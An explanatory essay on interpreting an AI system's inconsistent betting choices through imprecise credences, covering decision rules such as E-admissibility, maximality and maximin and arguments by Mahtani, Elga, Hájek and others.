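# Can imprecise credences explain away any inconsistency in an AI system's choices?

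## Reading credences from an AI system's choices

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Economists and philosophers have long inferred people's credences from the bets they take and the prices they pay. Researchers now do the same with AI systems, mostly language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The method is harder to apply when a system's choices are inconsistent. For example, a system may pay a high price for a bet and then turn down the same bet at a low price, so no single number can be its credence. One response is to treat the system's beliefs as imprecise and describe them with a set of credences. Philosophers had good reasons for developing this idea to describe people, but when it is applied to machines, one might suspect that a large enough set will fit whatever the system does.

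### What a ticket price reveals

Take a proposition R, say that it will rain in Paris tomorrow, and a ticket that pays 1 dollar if R is true and nothing if R is false. An interpreter offers the ticket to a system at a price of q dollars. Whether the system should buy depends on its credence in R, which we can call x, and on its utilities, the numbers that measure how much it values each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the credence that it will come about. If utility is linear in money, so that each extra cent is worth as much as the last, buying brings 1 − q when R is true and −q when it is false. The expected utility of buying is therefore

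x(1 − q) + (1 − x)(−q) = x − q.

Refusing yields 0 either way, so a system that maximises expected utility buys only if its credence x is at least the price q, and refuses only if x is at most q. The interpreter can therefore infer a bound on the credence from each choice. If the system buys at 0.30 and refuses at 0.45, its credence lies from 0.30 to 0.45, inclusive, and further offers at prices in between narrow this range.

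Inferring credences from choices depends on knowing the utilities. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of a woman deciding whether to stop for milk on her way home. Stopping has a utility of 9 whether or not there is milk at home, while walking on has a utility of 10 if there is milk and 5 if there isn't. If her credence that there is milk is 0.5, walking on has an expected utility of 7.5, so she should stop. Walking on is better only if her credence is above 0.8. An observer who knows her utilities and sees her walk past the shop can therefore conclude that she is fairly sure there is milk at home, but one who doesn't know them can conclude very little, since she may simply dislike shops.

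Experimenters who study language models usually get around this by writing the payoffs into the prompt. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did so for 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and pairs of conditions in social science experiments, where the model had to forecast which would score higher. They asked each model 16 questions about each case. Some called for a probability, but most called for a decision, and many of these were the same decision in different words: act if the probability exceeds a threshold, act given how much worse one kind of error is than the other, or take a bet that gains r points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. The break-even probability is 1/(r + 1) in all three versions, so the bet with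 r = 4 amounts to our ticket at a price of 0.20.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted one number per case, a latent degree of belief, and checked whether the number inferred from some of a model's answers predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions shifted with the wording. They often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could also produce this shift, so it need not be a defect in the models' beliefs. From here on we keep utility linear in money, so any misfit must come from the credences.

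### Interpretationism

Whether a number of this kind counts as a belief is a philosophical question, and interpretationism is the view that fits the method most easily. On the definition that Smolin and Wilder take from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and trace it to the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson.

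In a comment on pauldfr's Substack, Goldstein defended the view by arguing that tectonic plates exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of the geological data. Likewise, beliefs and desires exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of behaviour, which is psychology's data. He argued that they are as real as the plates, and that nobody has to find a structured representation inside the system first. Representationalists disagree, because they think a belief is an internal state with the right content and choices are at best evidence of it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both views and look for both internal representations and dispositions to act.

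Under interpretationism, a system has beliefs only if we can predict its behaviour by applying some standard of what a rational agent with those beliefs would do. Predictability alone is not enough, since, as Wilder observes in *do llms have beliefs*, a system can be perfectly predictable and have no beliefs. The usual standard is expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences are coherent enough must act as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function under some probability function, and we can call that probability function its beliefs. Wilder warns that without a standard of rationality, one can rationalise any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs.

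A representationalist who doubts an attribution of imprecise credences can at least hope to check it by examining the network's internals. An interpretationist thinks no fact beyond the behaviour settles what the system's credences are, so if imprecise credences fit the behaviour too easily, nothing else supports attributing them.

### Sets of credence functions

Savage's theorem gives a single probability function, which assigns a precise credence to every proposition the agent can consider. Many philosophers think this is more precision than anyone has or should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.75 that global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Nothing in the evidence favours 0.75 over 0.75001 or 0.7497, yet the orthodox theory requires a single exact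 value.

The alternative is to model belief with a set of probability functions. Bas van Fraassen called this set the agent's representor, and Isaac Levi called it a credal set. As Mahtani explains, the agent has whatever attitudes all the functions share. If every function assigns R at least 0.1, the agent's credence in R is at least 0.1. If some functions assign R a higher value than another proposition S and others assign it a lower one, there is no answer to which the agent finds more likely. The values that the functions assign to a proposition form its band, for instance 0.1 to 0.8.

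Another reason to use imprecise credences, besides the arbitrariness of exact numbers, is that evidence can be unspecific. Suppose you have watched one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and know nothing about a second coin. A precise credence of 0.5 in heads looks right for the first coin, and by symmetry for the second as well, although you have plenty of evidence about the first and none about the second. James Joyce describes the evidence in the two cases as having the same balance but different weight. A representor can reflect this difference in weight, since every member assigns exactly 0.5 to heads for the familiar coin, while the values for the unknown coin may range from 0 to 1. Joyce also holds that credences should be no sharper than the evidence requires, so a precise credence about the unknown coin would be a mistake, whereas others permit imprecision without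 requiring it.

Defenders of precise credences can reply that the two credences of 0.5 differ in how far they would move after one more toss, and that a single probability function captures this difference. But the difference doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the familiar coin, because both bets have the same expected utility at the moment of choice.

Choices of that sort are the closest human precedent for the problem with AI systems. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard case in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", though some experiments suggest this pattern is rarer than its fame implies. The first preference requires a higher credence in red than in blue and the second requires the reverse, so no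 single probability function yields both. A representor in which red gets 1/3 and blue gets anything from 0 to 2/3 permits both.

Richard Jeffrey and others arrived at sets of probability functions by starting from preferences. Suppose an agent has no preference between some of its options, which is different from finding them equally good. There will be many coherent ways to fill the gaps in its preferences, each with its own probability function, and the set of all those functions can represent the agent's beliefs.

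Levi also insisted on distinguishing an agent who has a precise credence that nobody, including the agent, has identified from an agent who has no precise credence. An interpreter who has made only a few offers is always ignorant of the agent's credences to some degree. A purchase at 0.30 and a refusal at 0.45 leave a range of candidates for x, but that range describes the interpreter's ignorance. Philosophers who defend representors are mostly concerned with agents who have no precise credence.

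### Three rules for choosing with a band

With a set of credences, "maximise expected utility" no longer picks out an option, because the option with the highest expected utility may differ from one member of the set to another. Suppose the band for R runs from 0.1 to 0.8 and the ticket costs 0.50. The expected utility of buying then ranges from −0.40 to +0.30, depending on the member, while refusing is worth 0 under all of them.

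Under **E-admissibility**, an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility under at least one member of the representor. Buying does so at a credence of 0.8 and refusing at 0.1, so the system may do either.

Under **maximality**, an option is permissible unless some single alternative has higher expected utility under every credence in the band. Neither option here meets that standard against the other, so the system may again choose either.

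Under **maximin**, the system chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across the representor is highest. The lowest is −0.40 for buying and 0 for refusing, so the system must refuse.

| Price of the ticket | E-admissibility and maximality | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Buy | Buy |
| From 0.10 to 0.80 | Either | Refuse (either at exactly 0.10) |
| Above 0.80 | Refuse | Refuse |

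E-admissibility and maximality are permissive rules. They may allow several options even when some credence functions in the system's set rate those options differently, and they don't determine which one the system will take. Mahtani illustrates the contrast with maximin using an agent whose credence in rain ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and a bet that costs £5 and returns £10 if it rains. A permissive rule lets her take or refuse the bet, whereas maximin requires her to refuse it, because at a credence of 0.4 the bet loses £1 on average.

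The two permissive rules, E-admissibility and maximality, always agree when there are only two options, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose the system can choose a free ticket that pays 1 dollar if R is true, a free ticket that pays 1 dollar if R is false, or 45 cents in cash. Whatever the credence in R, one of the tickets is worth at least 50 cents, so the cash is never the best option and E-admissibility excludes it. But neither ticket is better than the cash under every credence in the band, because the ticket on R is worth only 10 cents at one end and the other ticket is worth only 20 cents at the other end. Maximality therefore permits the cash, and maximin requires it.

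### Buying at 0.60 and refusing at 0.40

Suppose a system buys the ticket on R at 0.60 and later, with the same evidence about R, refuses the same ticket at 0.40. The purchase requires a credence of at least 0.60 and the refusal a credence of at most 0.40, so no precise credence fits both choices. The interpreter also cannot say that the system changed its mind in response to something it learned.

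It matters that the same agent makes both choices. Goldstein, in his comment on pauldfr's blog, treats each conversation with a language model as roughly its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. On that view, two conversations that disagree are no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. So suppose both offers come in the same conversation. An interpreter could still attribute one of the choices to noise, or say that separate belief states guided them.

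A representor that contains 0.4 and 0.6 makes both buying at 0.60 and refusing at 0.40 permissible under E-admissibility and maximality. At a price of 0.60, buying and refusing both have an expected utility of 0 under the credence of 0.6, so buying is among the best options. At a price of 0.40, they tie in the same way under the credence of 0.4, so refusing is among the best options. A slightly wider range of credences would make both choices permissible without relying on ties.

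The puzzle remains if the system follows maximin. Such a system pays for this ticket only up to the lowest value in its band, so it behaves just like a system with that value as its precise credence. That value would have to be both at least 0.60 and at most 0.40, which is impossible. The solution therefore depends on the permissive rule as much as on the set.

The explanation also depends on which side of Levi's distinction the set falls. If 0.4 and 0.6 were merely the interpreter's candidates for the system's one true credence, one of them would have to account for both choices, and neither does. (Katie Steele makes the corresponding point about Ellsberg's urn.) So the interpreter has to claim that the system's own state of belief is imprecise. A band from 0.4 to 0.6 would also have permitted the system to refuse at 0.60 and buy at 0.40, to buy both times, or to refuse both times.

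## Three ways to build a set of credences from inconsistent choices

An interpreter can build a set of credences from a purchase at 0.60 and a refusal at 0.40 in at least three ways. The set could contain the credences that fit both choices, the credences that fit the two choices best, or enough credences that each choice fits at least one of them. Inconsistency affects these sets very differently, and the suspicion that a large enough set fits anything applies only to the third.

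### Credences that fit every choice

A system's compatible set contains the credences that fit all of its choices. A new choice can remove credences from this set but never add any. For example, if a system has bought at 0.30 and refused at 0.45, then buying at 0.35 raises the bottom of the set from 0.30 to 0.35. The width of the set reflects only the interpreter's uncertainty.

After a purchase at 0.60 and a refusal at 0.40, the compatible set is empty, and no later choice can add credences back to it. So nobody can use this set to explain away inconsistency. If anything, it is too strict, since one mistake among a thousand otherwise consistent choices could also empty it.

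### Credences that fit best

An interpreter who expects some misfit can instead keep the credences that fit best, including all of them if several tie. This requires a way to score the fit. One option is to work out how much expected utility the system's choices would cost it if its credence were x. Buying at q costs q − x if x is below q, refusing at q costs x − q if x is above q, and a choice that fits costs nothing. The total for the two choices is

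max(0, 0.60 − x) + max(0, x − 0.40).

At a credence of 0.5, each choice costs 0.10. At 0.4 the purchase costs 0.20 and the refusal costs nothing, while at 0.6 the purchase costs nothing and the refusal costs 0.20. As the credence rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the cost of the purchase falls by the same amount as the cost of the refusal rises, so the total is 0.20 throughout this range. This is the 20 cents the system would have saved by refusing at 0.60 and buying the same ticket at 0.40. Credences outside the range have higher totals, such as 0.30 at both 0.3 and 0.7. The best-fit set is therefore the band from 0.4 to 0.6.

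Another option is to count the choices that conflict with each credence. Credences from 0 to 0.4 conflict only with the purchase, and credences from 0.6 to 1 conflict only with the refusal. Credences strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 conflict with both, because they recommend refusing at 0.60 and buying at 0.40, the opposite of what the system did. The best-fit set is therefore two separate ranges, 0 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1. Squaring each cost before adding instead gives a single credence of 0.5.

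One more choice can also break a tie. If the system buys at 0.60 a second time, the total cost is lowest only at 0.6, and the number of misfits is lowest from 0.6 to 1. The score stops mattering only when some credence fits every choice, because the cost and the number of misfits are then both zero for exactly the credences in the compatible set.

The philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson defend imprecise credences with an argument that relies on a best-fit set. They begin with a version of interpretationism, on which your mental state is the set of probability and utility functions that rationalise your behavioural dispositions as well as possible. This set may contain more than one probability function, in which case nothing else could make one of them your real credence function, so your credal state is indeterminate. This is one of their three arguments that indeterminate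 credences are rationally permissible and perhaps required.

They admit only the functions that do "as well as possible", meaning that no other function does better over your behaviour as a whole, so an interpreter can't add one just to cover an awkward choice. They also count dispositions as well as actual choices. After two choices, functions may tie only because the interpreter has made too few offers. If the functions would still tie after every offer the interpreter could make, more evidence about your behaviour wouldn't break the tie.

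Schwarz, in *Indeterminacy of representation and representation of indeterminacy*, thinks that when credence functions tie, a set of them models your beliefs better than the claim that you have one precise function but it is indeterminate which. The argument compares credence with language. The way people use words doesn't fix precise meanings for them. "Mount Everest has sharp boundaries" would be true in any precise language but is false in English, so English is not a precise language that nobody has managed to identify. Likewise, if your beliefs are indeterminate, every precise function misrepresents them. Schwarz also opposes averaging the functions in the set into a single one, and suggests that the set might help explain why people are sometimes reluctant and inconsistent in their decisions.

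A best-fit set won't always provide that explanation. The band from 0.4 to 0.6 permits both of the system's choices under a permissive rule. But after the second purchase at 0.60, the best-fit set by total cost contains only 0.6, which doesn't permit refusing at 0.40. No other credence fits the choices better than the members of a best-fit set, but some of the behaviour may still look like a mistake.

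### Enough credences to permit each choice

The direct method is for the interpreter to keep adding credences until the set permits every choice, which makes it adequate. Under either permissive rule, our two choices require only that the set contain a credence of at least 0.60 and one of at most 0.40. The pair of 0.4 and 0.6 is enough, but so is the band from 0.2 to 0.9, or from 0 to 1.

Every member of the compatible set must fit every choice, whereas an adequate set only needs at least one member that fits any given choice. Inconsistent choices therefore leave the compatible set empty, but an interpreter can accommodate them in an adequate set by adding members. If the system later buys at 0.85 and refuses at 0.15, the interpreter needs one member of at least 0.85 and another of at most 0.15. No choice ever forces the interpreter to remove a member, because the set stays adequate even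 if one credence fits none of the choices, as long as other members fit them.

| Choices | Compatible set | Best fit by total cost | Best fit by number of misfits | Members an adequate set needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at 0.30, refuses at 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.45 | One of at least 0.30 and one of at most 0.45 (a single credence can be both) |
| Buys at 0.60, refuses at 0.40 | Empty | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1 | One of at least 0.60 and one of at most 0.40 |
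| Buys at 0.60 twice, refuses at 0.40 once | Empty | 0.6 only | 0.6 to 1 | One of at least 0.60 and one of at most 0.40 |

This is why the triviality worry is about adequate sets. An interpreter who relies on the compatible set has to give up after the second choice. With a best-fit set, the score determines which credences are included, and the interpreter must still acknowledge a total cost of 0.20 or one misfit. But an interpreter building an adequate set can always make it bigger, and needs a further rule for choosing which of the many adequate sets to attribute.

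### Unstable betting

A permissive rule allows a system with a band from 0.4 to 0.6 to buy at 0.60 and refuse at 0.40, but it gives us no reason to expect that the system will. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, offers a reason. She considers bets of the same form as our ticket, on whether it will rain in London at midday on a New Year's Day several years away. You would gladly pay 1 cent for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and you would reject it at 99 cents. At 45 cents you might waver, and if someone pushed you to decide, you could easily have gone the other way with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani compares this with glancing at a large jar of sweets and having to say whether it holds at least 150.

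In her terms, your betting is unstable at a price if, with the same evidence and preferences, you would accept the bet in some close possible worlds and reject it in others. With an imprecise credence, your choices will typically be unstable at prices inside your band and reliable outside it, whereas with a precise credence they are unstable at only one price. For example, if you know that a coin is fair, you might either accept or reject a ticket on heads only when its price is 0.50.

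Mahtani thinks the instability typically shows up over time as well. Suppose a bookie offers you tickets at 0.50 and 0.51, and you accept both on a whim. Five minutes later the bookie tells you the betting slips have blown away, cancels the bets, and offers you the same tickets again. This time you might refuse both. A system that buys at 0.60 and later refuses at 0.40 could be doing the same sort of thing.

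She calls the instability typical but not necessary, because an agent could arbitrarily adopt a policy of accepting whenever its evidence and preferences don't settle the matter. With a band from 0.4 to 0.6, such an agent would buy at every price up to 0.60 and refuse at every price above it. Someone who saw only its choices would conclude that it had a precise credence of 0.6.

Unstable betting is also a problem for the best-fit approach. Take a system that always buys below 0.40, always refuses above 0.60, and is equally likely to buy or refuse at any price in between. Every credence from 0.40 to 0.60 misfits about half of the choices at the unstable prices, so all the credences in this band tie on the number of misfits. But misfits cost more when the price is further from the credence, so the total cost is lowest at the midpoint, 0.50. This reverses the two-choice case, where total cost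 gave the band and the number of misfits excluded its interior. So whether Hájek and Smithson's argument makes this system's credence imprecise depends on the measure of how well a function rationalises the system's dispositions. Mahtani grants that one could assign a precise credence to an unstable bettor, perhaps as some sort of average of its actual and potential bets.

The close possibilities are mostly hypothetical for people, but an interpreter can approximate them for a language model by running the same prompt many times, since the model usually chooses its words partly at random. This would show whether the model's choices are unstable and at which prices, but not whether an imprecise credence causes the instability.

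### A set of sets

Mahtani (2018), in *The dispositional account of credence*, goes further and models an agent's credal state directly by its choices across these possibilities. She uses a test from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. The agent names a rate p at which it would swap a guaranteed payment of p times S for a payment of S that is made only if a proposition is true. It must name p before learning whether S is positive or negative, so it may end up on either side of the bet and has a reason to choose carefully. If you know a coin is fair, you would name 0.5 for heads in every close possible world. For the proposition that your neighbour has at least one tin of sardines in her cupboard, you might name 0.356 in one world and 0.357 in another.

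For each scenario in which the agent faces such a test, the model uses the set of all credence functions that fit its answers there. Many functions fit, because a test on sardines leaves open what they assign to everything else. Mahtani then collects the sets into a "mega-set", which represents the agent's credal state. If you say 0.4 about the sardines in one scenario and 0.6 in another, the mega-set contains one set of functions that all assign 0.4 and another whose functions all assign 0.6. Similarly, a purchase at 0.60 and a refusal at 0.40 would give one set of functions that assign R at least 0.60 and another whose functions assign it at most 0.40. The mega-set is close to an adequate set, but it also records which functions go with which choice.

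More controversially, Mahtani includes functions that break the rules of probability, which lets her model irrational agents. Suppose that in a single scenario you give 0.4 for the proposition about sardines and 0.5 for its negation. The two should add up to 1, so no probability function fits, and a model limited to probability functions would have an empty set for that scenario. Including the other functions lets the model represent both answers, so it can help predict what you would do.

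She thinks these functions are useful even for rational agents, and argues for this with an example from Roger White. You have no evidence about a proposition P. Someone who knows whether P is true takes a fair coin, covers both faces, and writes "P" on the heads side if P is true and on the tails side if it is false, with "not P" on the other side. The coin lands with "P" facing up. You can now be certain that P is true if and only if the coin landed heads, although you have learned nothing that bears on how likely either is. Suppose you still bet on heads at exactly 0.5, but when someone asks about P alone, you might name any number between 0 and 1. Under E-admissibility, an ordinary representor then needs probability functions that give P all those values. Each function assigns probability 1 to P and heads having the same truth value, so it must give heads the same value as P. The band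 for heads therefore stretches from 0 to 1, even though you only bet on heads at 0.5. The mega-set keeps your value for heads at 0.5, but only because it includes functions that assign, say, 0.3 to P and 0.5 to heads while also assigning 1 to their having the same truth value.

### Does the account constrain behaviour or record it?

Mahtani asks whether the decision rule that goes with her account is normative or descriptive. Under the rule, an agent's choices in any scenario should fit all the functions in some set within the mega-set. But the agent's dispositions determine which sets are in the mega-set, so the rule permits whatever the agent is already disposed to do. She accepts that this is circular, but replies that ordinary representors have the same problem on any broadly functionalist view, because choices determine which functions belong to the representor, and the representor then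 determines which choices are permissible. The same circularity arises when an interpreter builds an adequate set from a system's choices and then uses that set to show that the choices are permissible.

The normative part of her account is a separate requirement of rationality. Within each scenario, some probability function must fit all of the agent's choices. The person who gives 0.4 and 0.5 for a proposition and its negation violates this requirement. Someone who gives a proposition 0.4 in one scenario and 0.6 in another can still meet it, because choices in different scenarios don't have to cohere.

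So a lot depends on what counts as one scenario. Mahtani says the term is probably vague and judgements about what is rationally permissible should guide how we apply it. She describes a clear case of a single scenario, in which the agent faces several choices in quick succession, knows in advance what they will be and in what order, cares about their combined outcome, and keeps the same evidence, preferences and powers of rationality throughout. If our system bought at 0.60 and refused at 0.40 under those conditions, it would be irrational. Even the non-probabilistic functions wouldn't help, since no function can assign R a value that is both at least 0.60 and at most 0.40. But if the first sale fell through before the second offer, the same two choices would belong to different scenarios and count as an ordinary case of imprecision.

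The account therefore constrains behaviour only if the interpreter decides where one scenario ends and the next begins without considering whether the choices agree. Across scenarios, it is a record of what the agent would do. It can be wrong, because it covers choices the agent never faced, but it can't explain those choices.

### Credences that don't show up in bets

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek objected in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) to defining credences by actual or potential bets. One problem, as Mahtani describes it, is that someone with a moral objection to betting might refuse to name a number or name one at random. The numbers would then vary from one possible world to the next, so the person's credence would count as imprecise in Mahtani's model even if it were precise. She thinks the right response is to include choices that don't involve overt betting, such as whether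 to walk or run when your train may be about to leave. But her own model uses only de Finetti's tests.

*The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* raises a different difficulty. A bet can affect whether the proposition it is about is true, so your credence in the proposition may differ from your credence that it would be true if you bet on it. For instance, someone who doubts that she will finish a draft by Friday might become much more confident if she bet money that she would. This problem doesn't arise for a bet on rain in Paris, but it may arise when an AI system bets on whether it will complete its next task.

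The moral objection could also apply to language models. If a developer trained a model to turn down anything that looks like gambling, the model would refuse the ticket on R at every price, and an interpreter who took the refusals at face value would conclude that its credence in R was 0.

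## The argument that a large enough set fits anything

Suppose a model refuses to buy tickets on R at any price above 0. At these prices it also refuses tickets on not-R, which pay 1 dollar if R is false. The refusals on R require a credence of 0 in R and the refusals on not-R require a credence of 1, so no single credence fits them all. A representor that contains both 0 and 1 permits all the refusals, even if the model refuses only because its developer trained it not to gamble. The same representor would also have permitted the model to buy every ticket at any price up to 1 dollar.

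An attribution that fits this easily may tell us nothing about the system. The charge has five premises:

1. A representor fits a choice if it permits that choice.
2. Under E-admissibility and maximality, adding members to a representor never makes a permissible option impermissible.
3. In a choice between two options, the vacuous representor, which contains every probability function, permits either option unless the other is better in every state of the world.
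4. Refusing is itself an option, so a representor can permit refusals in the same way as purchases.
5. A hypothesis that would have fitted almost any outcome gains almost nothing from fitting the actual one.

If all five claims hold, finding a representor that fits a system's inconsistent choices gives us almost no reason to think the system has imprecise credences. The claims about adding members and about the vacuous representor are mathematical results. The claims about what counts as fitting a choice and how much evidence a fit provides are more open to dispute.

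### What counts as fitting a choice

Under the first premise, when a system buys the ticket at 0.60, the interpreter concludes only that buying was permissible, and refusing may have been permissible too. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) starts from stronger information, namely which options a decision-maker definitely rejects from a given menu. A representor agrees with these data only if, under every member, each rejected option has a lower expected utility than some remaining option.

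If we read the system's purchase at 0.60 and its refusal at 0.40 as definite rejections of the alternative, no representor fits both, for the same reason that the compatible set was empty. Inconsistent choices would then refute imprecise credences as quickly as they refute precise ones. But a single purchase is poor evidence that the system would never have refused at that price.

A stricter decision rule could also limit what a large set can fit. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, describes a rule on which an option is permissible only if it maximises expected utility under every function in the representor. Adding functions could then only reduce the permissible options, so a larger set would be harder to fit to the choices. Roberts rejects the rule because people in ordinary situations would be irrational whatever they did. With a band from 0.1 to 0.8 and a ticket priced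 at 0.50, for example, neither buying nor refusing would be permissible.

Roberts also considers a strict rule, on which the agent designates one function in the representor and maximises expected utility under it. A system that followed this rule would choose exactly as if it had that one precise credence. Roberts says that if dispositions to act reveal a person's credences, it is unclear that there is any real difference between following this rule and having the precise credence. An interpretationist should say there is none, so of the three rules, only the permissive ones could make sense of inconsistent choices.

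### Adding credences never forbids a permissible choice

Take an option X, a representor P, and any larger representor Q that contains every credence function p in P.

Under the rule of *E-admissibility*, if X is permissible given P, then X has the highest expected utility, or ties for it, on some p in P. That p is also in Q, so X is permissible given Q.

Under *maximality*, if X is permissible given P, then for each alternative Y there is some p in P under which X does at least as well as Y. Each such p is also in Q, so X is permissible given Q.

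Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, describes the same property in reverse, saying that the more determinate our beliefs are, the fewer options count as optimal. Maximin lacks this property. A system whose only credence in R is 0.6 must buy the ticket at 0.50, because buying has an expected utility of 0.10. If we add a credence of 0.4, the lowest expected utility of buying falls to −0.10, so maximin requires the system to refuse the ticket it previously had to buy.

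Troffaes gives a richer example with six options that depend on a coin toss, where the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. One option pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. At a credence of 0.5 in heads, its expected utility is 2.50, the highest of the six. At 0.28, its expected utility falls to 2.28, so maximin selects a guaranteed 2.35 instead. E-admissibility and maximality both still permit the option that was best at 0.5.

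Under a permissive rule, there is a single representor that permits every choice in a pattern exactly when each choice, taken by itself, is permissible under some representor. Combining the members of those representors gives a set that permits all the choices, even if the choices are inconsistent with one another.

### What the vacuous set permits

The vacuous representor, the set of all probability functions, contains every other representor, so it permits any choice that some representor permits. The natural way to find the limits of what imprecise credences can accommodate is therefore to check which choices the vacuous representor rules out.

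In a choice between X and Y with a finite number of possible states, X is permissible if it does at least as well as Y in some state. The vacuous representor contains every probability function, including one that gives that state probability 1, and under that function X has at least the expected utility of Y. If Y is better in every state, it has a higher expected utility under every function, so X is impermissible.

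Only two states matter for our ticket. Buying at a price between 0 and 1 is better than refusing if R is true and worse if R is false, so the vacuous representor permits both. It forbids paying 1.10, because the buyer then loses 10 cents even if R is true. At a price of exactly 1, buying is as good as refusing if R is true and worse if R is false. Troffaes would exclude this purchase before considering credences, since refusing is never worse and sometimes better. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, finds that principle dubious and thinks adding it to the permissive rules would be somewhat ad hoc. The disagreement hardly matters for an interpreter, because it affects the ticket only at prices of exactly 0 and 1.

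Refusals need no separate treatment as long as we know what refusing is worth. A ticket and a refusal make a choice between two options, one of which pays 0 in every state. (With three options the vacuous representor can exclude more, as E-admissibility excluded the 45 cents in cash.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, against some behaviourists, that choices can distinguish having no preference between two options from finding them equally good if one option is slightly improved. This suggests a test for whether a refusal comes from an imprecise credence. Suppose a system refuses the ticket at 0.50. If its credence is exactly 0.5, it should buy when the price drops to 0.49, but if its credence is a band from 0.4 to 0.6, it may either buy or refuse. A second refusal would therefore count against the precise credence, but neither result would count against the band.

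New evidence doesn't constrain the vacuous representor either. Suppose the system learns something that is twice as likely if R is true as if R is false. By the usual rule for updating, a credence of 0.5 in R rises to 2/3, but credences of 0 and 1 don't change. The updated values still fill the whole range from 0 to 1, so the system may still buy or refuse at any price in between. Philosophers call this belief inertia. It didn't trouble the statistician Peter Walley. He called the vacuous models "rather trivial", which he thought appropriate for complete ignorance, though he didn't expect them to be much use in practice. Susanna Rinard concludes instead that a vacuous prior is never a legitimate state of belief.

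Banning the vacuous representor would not answer the objection, because an interpreter can get nearly the same freedom from a set that is merely wide. Suppose we offer the system ten tickets on R, priced from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.10. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of buying and refusing, and a band from 0.05 to 0.95 permits all of them. This band does respond to evidence. If the system learns something a hundred times as likely if R is true, the lowest value rises from 0.05 to about 0.84, so the system would have to buy at 0.80. But if it refused, the interpreter could say that the band had started at 0.01, so the lowest value would now be only about 0.50 and the refusal would be permitted.

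### Forgoing a sure gain and buying a sure loss

Two examples show how much a representor can absorb when the interpreter judges each choice singly. The first is from Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*:

- Bet A loses 10 dollars if R is true and wins 15 if R is false.
- Bet B wins 15 dollars if R is true and loses 10 if R is false.

Someone who accepts both bets wins one and loses the other, gaining 5 dollars whatever happens, while someone who refuses both gains nothing. With a credence of x in R, the expected utility of bet A is 15 − 25x and that of bet B is 25x − 10. Refusing A therefore requires a credence of at least 0.60, and refusing B requires a credence of at most 0.40. These are the same bounds as from buying the ticket at 0.60 and refusing it at 0.40, so a representor that contains 0.4 and 0.6 permits both refusals.

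In the second example, a system buys a ticket on R for 0.70 and a ticket on not-R for 0.70. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the system spends 1.40, receives 1 and is certain to lose 0.40. Buying the first ticket requires a credence in R of at least 0.70, and buying the second requires a credence in R of at most 0.30, so a band from 0.30 to 0.70 permits both purchases.

If we sold the two tickets only as a bundle for 1.40, no representor would permit the purchase, because refusing is 0.40 better in both states. Chandler makes the corresponding point about Elga's bets. Accepting both is better than refusing both in every state, but the agent never faces a choice between the two, because it decides on one bet at a time. Refusing each bet is better than accepting it in one state and worse in the other. A principle that forbids choosing an option when another is better in every state therefore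 doesn't, by itself, forbid refusing A and then B.

### Elga's case against imprecise credences

Elga used the two bets to argue that perfectly rational agents never have imprecise credences. In his version, you know in advance that you will be offered B after A, your opinion about R stays the same, and you care only about money. His main premise is that a perfectly rational agent would accept at least one of the bets. He admits that he has no further argument for this and invites readers to imagine someone turning both down. Agents with precise credences meet the requirement, since turning down both bets would take a credence that is both at least 0.60 and at most 0.40, which is impossible.

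He then looks for a decision rule that would require an agent with a band from 0.1 to 0.8 to accept at least one bet, which permissive rules don't. If the agent bet according to the midpoint, she would value a 100-dollar ticket at exactly 45 dollars, and anyone who thinks her evidence is too unspecific for a precise credence should find that price just as suspicious.

Elga also considers rules that link one choice to the next. Under one rule, acting narrows your band, so refusing A leaves you with a band from 0.6 to 0.8, and you then accept B. But then putting on a rain poncho would have to make you confident of rain, and wearing a suede jacket confident that it will stay dry, although your clothes tell you nothing about the weather. Other rules require you to make a plan and follow it, or forbid refusing both A and B while permitting each refusal on its own. Against these, Elga argues that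 someone who has refused A and someone who was never offered A face the same choice about B in every respect they care about, so rationality can't require more of one than of the other.

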